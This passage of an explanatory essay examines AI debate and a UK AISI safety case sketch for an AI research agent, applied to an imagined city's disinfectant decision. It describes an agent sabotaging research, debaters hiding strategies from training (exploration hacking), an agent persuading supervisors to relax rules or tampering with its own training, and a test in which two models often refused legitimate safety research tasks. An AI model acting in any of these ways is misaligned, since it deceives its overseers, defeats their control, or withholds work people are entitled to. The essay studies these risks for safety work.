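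Acting on an answer can cause such a change. Once the city has switched, its engineers will start asking about ammonia-feeding bacteria and the ratio of chlorine to ammonia. A system trained mostly on questions from chlorinated networks may have seen few of these, and the judges may be less prepared for them too. In the comments on the forum version of UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch, a critic worried that debaters could push human judges, gradually or suddenly, into questions the judges had never considered. Irving broadly agreed. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when the questions drift too far, but acknowledged that they would be of little use if the important questions all lay beyond that point.

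### A safety case that tolerates errors

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues describes a use in which a small error rate might be good enough. An AI company uses an AI agent to do AI research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it questions, and it runs for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take a human one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre.

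The developers train the agent by debate before they use it. During use, debaters argue over each of its actions, with questions such as "Is this the right next action?", and the developers train the agent further on the results. The final paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the agent trained as a checker debates the paper several times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time. Repeating the debate helps less if every debate tends to miss the same flaw.

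The argument that this is safe has four parts, each with gaps that Buhl and colleagues acknowledge:

| Claim | Support they propose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play nearly as well as they can | Further training brings little improvement | A way to show that the debaters are not avoiding strategies that would earn more |
| Debaters who play this well are right on all but a small share of questions | A proof about the protocol, and trial debates to test the judges | Evidence that real arguments are sturdy, and a way to measure human error where nobody knows the answer |
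| The error rate will not grow much in use | Continued training | An alternative for settings where a few errors would be disastrous |
| The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Protection against new abilities, and against statements that are true but misleading |

The last claim depends on the stakes being low, an idea that Buhl and colleagues take from Paul Christiano. Let *D* be the largest loss one decision can cause and *k* the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. The stakes are low if *D* × *k* is small compared with everything at risk. If the training signal is perfect, the total loss over *T* decisions grows no faster than *D* × *k* × √*T*, so the average loss per decision shrinks toward zero as *T* grows. If the signal leaves a share ε′ of answers wrong, there is an additional loss proportional to *D*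 × ε′ × *T*, and the average no longer shrinks to zero. A council that makes only one decision can't rely on this averaging.

Buhl and colleagues also define *Z*, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad:

| Bad actions needed (*Z*) | Chance that a session contains at least that many |
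|---|---|
| 1 | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | About 54% |
| 20 | About 1 in 300 |
| 30 | Less than 1 in a million |

A 1% error rate is therefore safe if sabotage takes 30 bad actions but useless if it takes only one, as with switching a whole city's disinfectant at once.

The independence assumption matters as much as the error rate. Over 100 sessions, a 1% rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent intending harm could put them all in one session. The resets and continued training are meant to prevent this, but UK AISI still lists it as an open problem and wants to fund research on ensuring that the errors left after training are not structured in a way that could subvert what people intended.

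Direct tests of sabotage offer a different kind of evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though two of the models, Claude Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5, often refused to do safety research tasks. UK AISI's research agenda would combine guarantees from training with tests of this kind and evidence from inside the models to make a safety case. More capable models have since come out, and a model that recognised such a test might behave well only during it.

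### How strong is the sketch?

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not that strong with current techniques". The gap in the first claim is called exploration hacking. Suppose Bob could win more often by pointing out a certain kind of flaw but never tries, perhaps because he doesn't want people to know about it. Training can't reinforce what he never does. One proposed check is to stop training Alice, keep training Bob against her, and see whether her reward falls. This works only if the extra training gets Bob to try pointing out the flaws he had been avoiding.

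A critic in the forum comments argued that completely solving exploration hacking would be almost as hard as alignment itself, because it would mean getting an AI system to reveal anything it knows that people could verify. The critic also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, so developers would never know when they had trained enough. These objections are strong against a guarantee for every possible system, but weaker against the sketch's narrower aim of covering systems that are only slightly superhuman. The critic thought it feasible to handle some cases at some levels of ability.

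A co-author conceded in the same thread that the low-stakes claim was the sketch's weakest part, partly because the deployment rules might not hold. The agent might persuade its supervisors to relax the rules, or interfere with its own continued training.

Another commenter argued that answering the most important questions, such as whether to release the next AI system or adopt a new form of governance, would require simulating the world, including the AI system itself, and could not see how a debate could approximate a proof about them. The sketch largely avoids this problem by limiting the agent to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, but the council's question is the kind the commenter described.

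The theory behind the sketch has improved since Buhl and colleagues wrote it. Prover-estimator debate was unpublished then, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published and corrected the proof. The protocol of Li and colleagues could now replace the average guarantee in the second claim with one for each question. Neither paper deals with exploration hacking, misleading statements or the strength of the data centre's walls. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in the 2026 version of their paper that the full sketch "has a lot more holes to fill".

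Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument to high-stakes settings. One idea is to debate many candidate actions before taking any of them. They also think people may be less likely to make more serious mistakes, so the remaining errors would do little harm. Washington is a counterexample. The loss of the lead dioxide crust was among the most serious things that could have gone wrong there, but its seriousness didn't make it easier to foresee.

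The council could not reuse this safety case unchanged. Its adviser would resemble the sketch's second copy of the AI system, the one that talks to developers and can't run code. Buhl and colleagues say this copy needs a separate argument covering persuasion, misleading advice and people's loss of skill through overreliance, but they don't provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique from the field of safety assurance, objects more generally to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case has to be specific to its context and change with it.

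### What to do when a condition fails

The council can still use debate when no theorem covers its question. It can ask a narrower question, run a reversible trial, wait for outcomes or leave the decision to people. The costs below are invented for the imaginary city.

**One option is to ask a narrower question.** A debate can settle whether the plan addresses every cause of lead release listed in EPA's workbook, because Bob can win by naming one it leaves out. This is better than asking whether the plan contains any untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues note that their own checker, which looks for untrue claims in research papers, might miss statements that are true but misleading. A narrow debate takes a few hours of a reviewer's time. But the council still has to work out what the answer means for lead in the tap water, and a plan that covers every known cause can fail because of an unknown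 one.

The council could start with a reversible trial, putting old pipes on rigs whose water no one drinks. This would take several months and some digging, and the by-products would stay in the tap water in the meantime, but a mistake would be much worse. If the rigs show no problem, the council could switch one of its 20 districts, sample 50 homes there every month, and stop the trial if four or more have high lead in any month. If 2% of homes normally have high lead, a month's sampling gives a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the switch raises the share to 10%, sampling detects the rise within one month 75% of the time and within two months 94% of the time, provided that each month's sample is independent.

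If lead rose as soon as the city switched, two months in one district would expose residents to two district-months of high lead, while switching all 20 districts and checking the results after two years would expose residents to 480. The staged switch replaces one high-stakes decision with several smaller ones and a short delay before correction, as the sketch requires. However, pipe scale changes slowly, so a good first two months would not justify switching the other 19 districts. The residents of the first district also take a risk on behalf of everyone else, so the council should ask for their agreement and give them filters. The utility can go back to chlorine quickly, but the pipe scale may recover more slowly.

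The council can **wait for outcomes**, postponing the decision until other cities' switches or its own rigs have produced results, and scoring both debaters' forecasts in the meantime. Waiting means more by-products. Suppose the benefit of a successful switch is spread evenly over ten years, so that a year's delay loses a tenth of it. If a failure would do 100 times as much harm as a success would do good, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of failure by more than a tenth of a percentage point. If a failure would do only twice as much harm, the wait has to lower that chance by more than three percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile only if new information is on its way. Otherwise, it amounts to choosing chlorine. If by-products are already above the legal limits, the council may not be free to wait.

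**People should make the decision.** A debate can't settle how many times worse a failed switch would be, because that depends on how residents weigh the risk of lead against the risk of by-products. As in the sketch, the council should keep such value judgements out of the debate. Council members can set the ratio, read the debate for objections they hadn't considered, and make the decision themselves. People can still be hasty or wrong, as Washington's officials were without any help from AI. To guard against overreliance on the debate, the city's engineers could write down their own forecasts before they read it. If the debate changes their minds, they should be able to point to the fact or test that did it.

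These options work best together. The council could spend a few thousand dollars digging up pipes to identify the scale inside them, use narrow debates to check the test records, and run the rigs through a summer. Its members would then vote on whether to switch the first district. If the rigs released high levels of lead even with phosphate, the council would keep chlorine and look for another way to cut by-products, such as removing more organic matter before disinfection.
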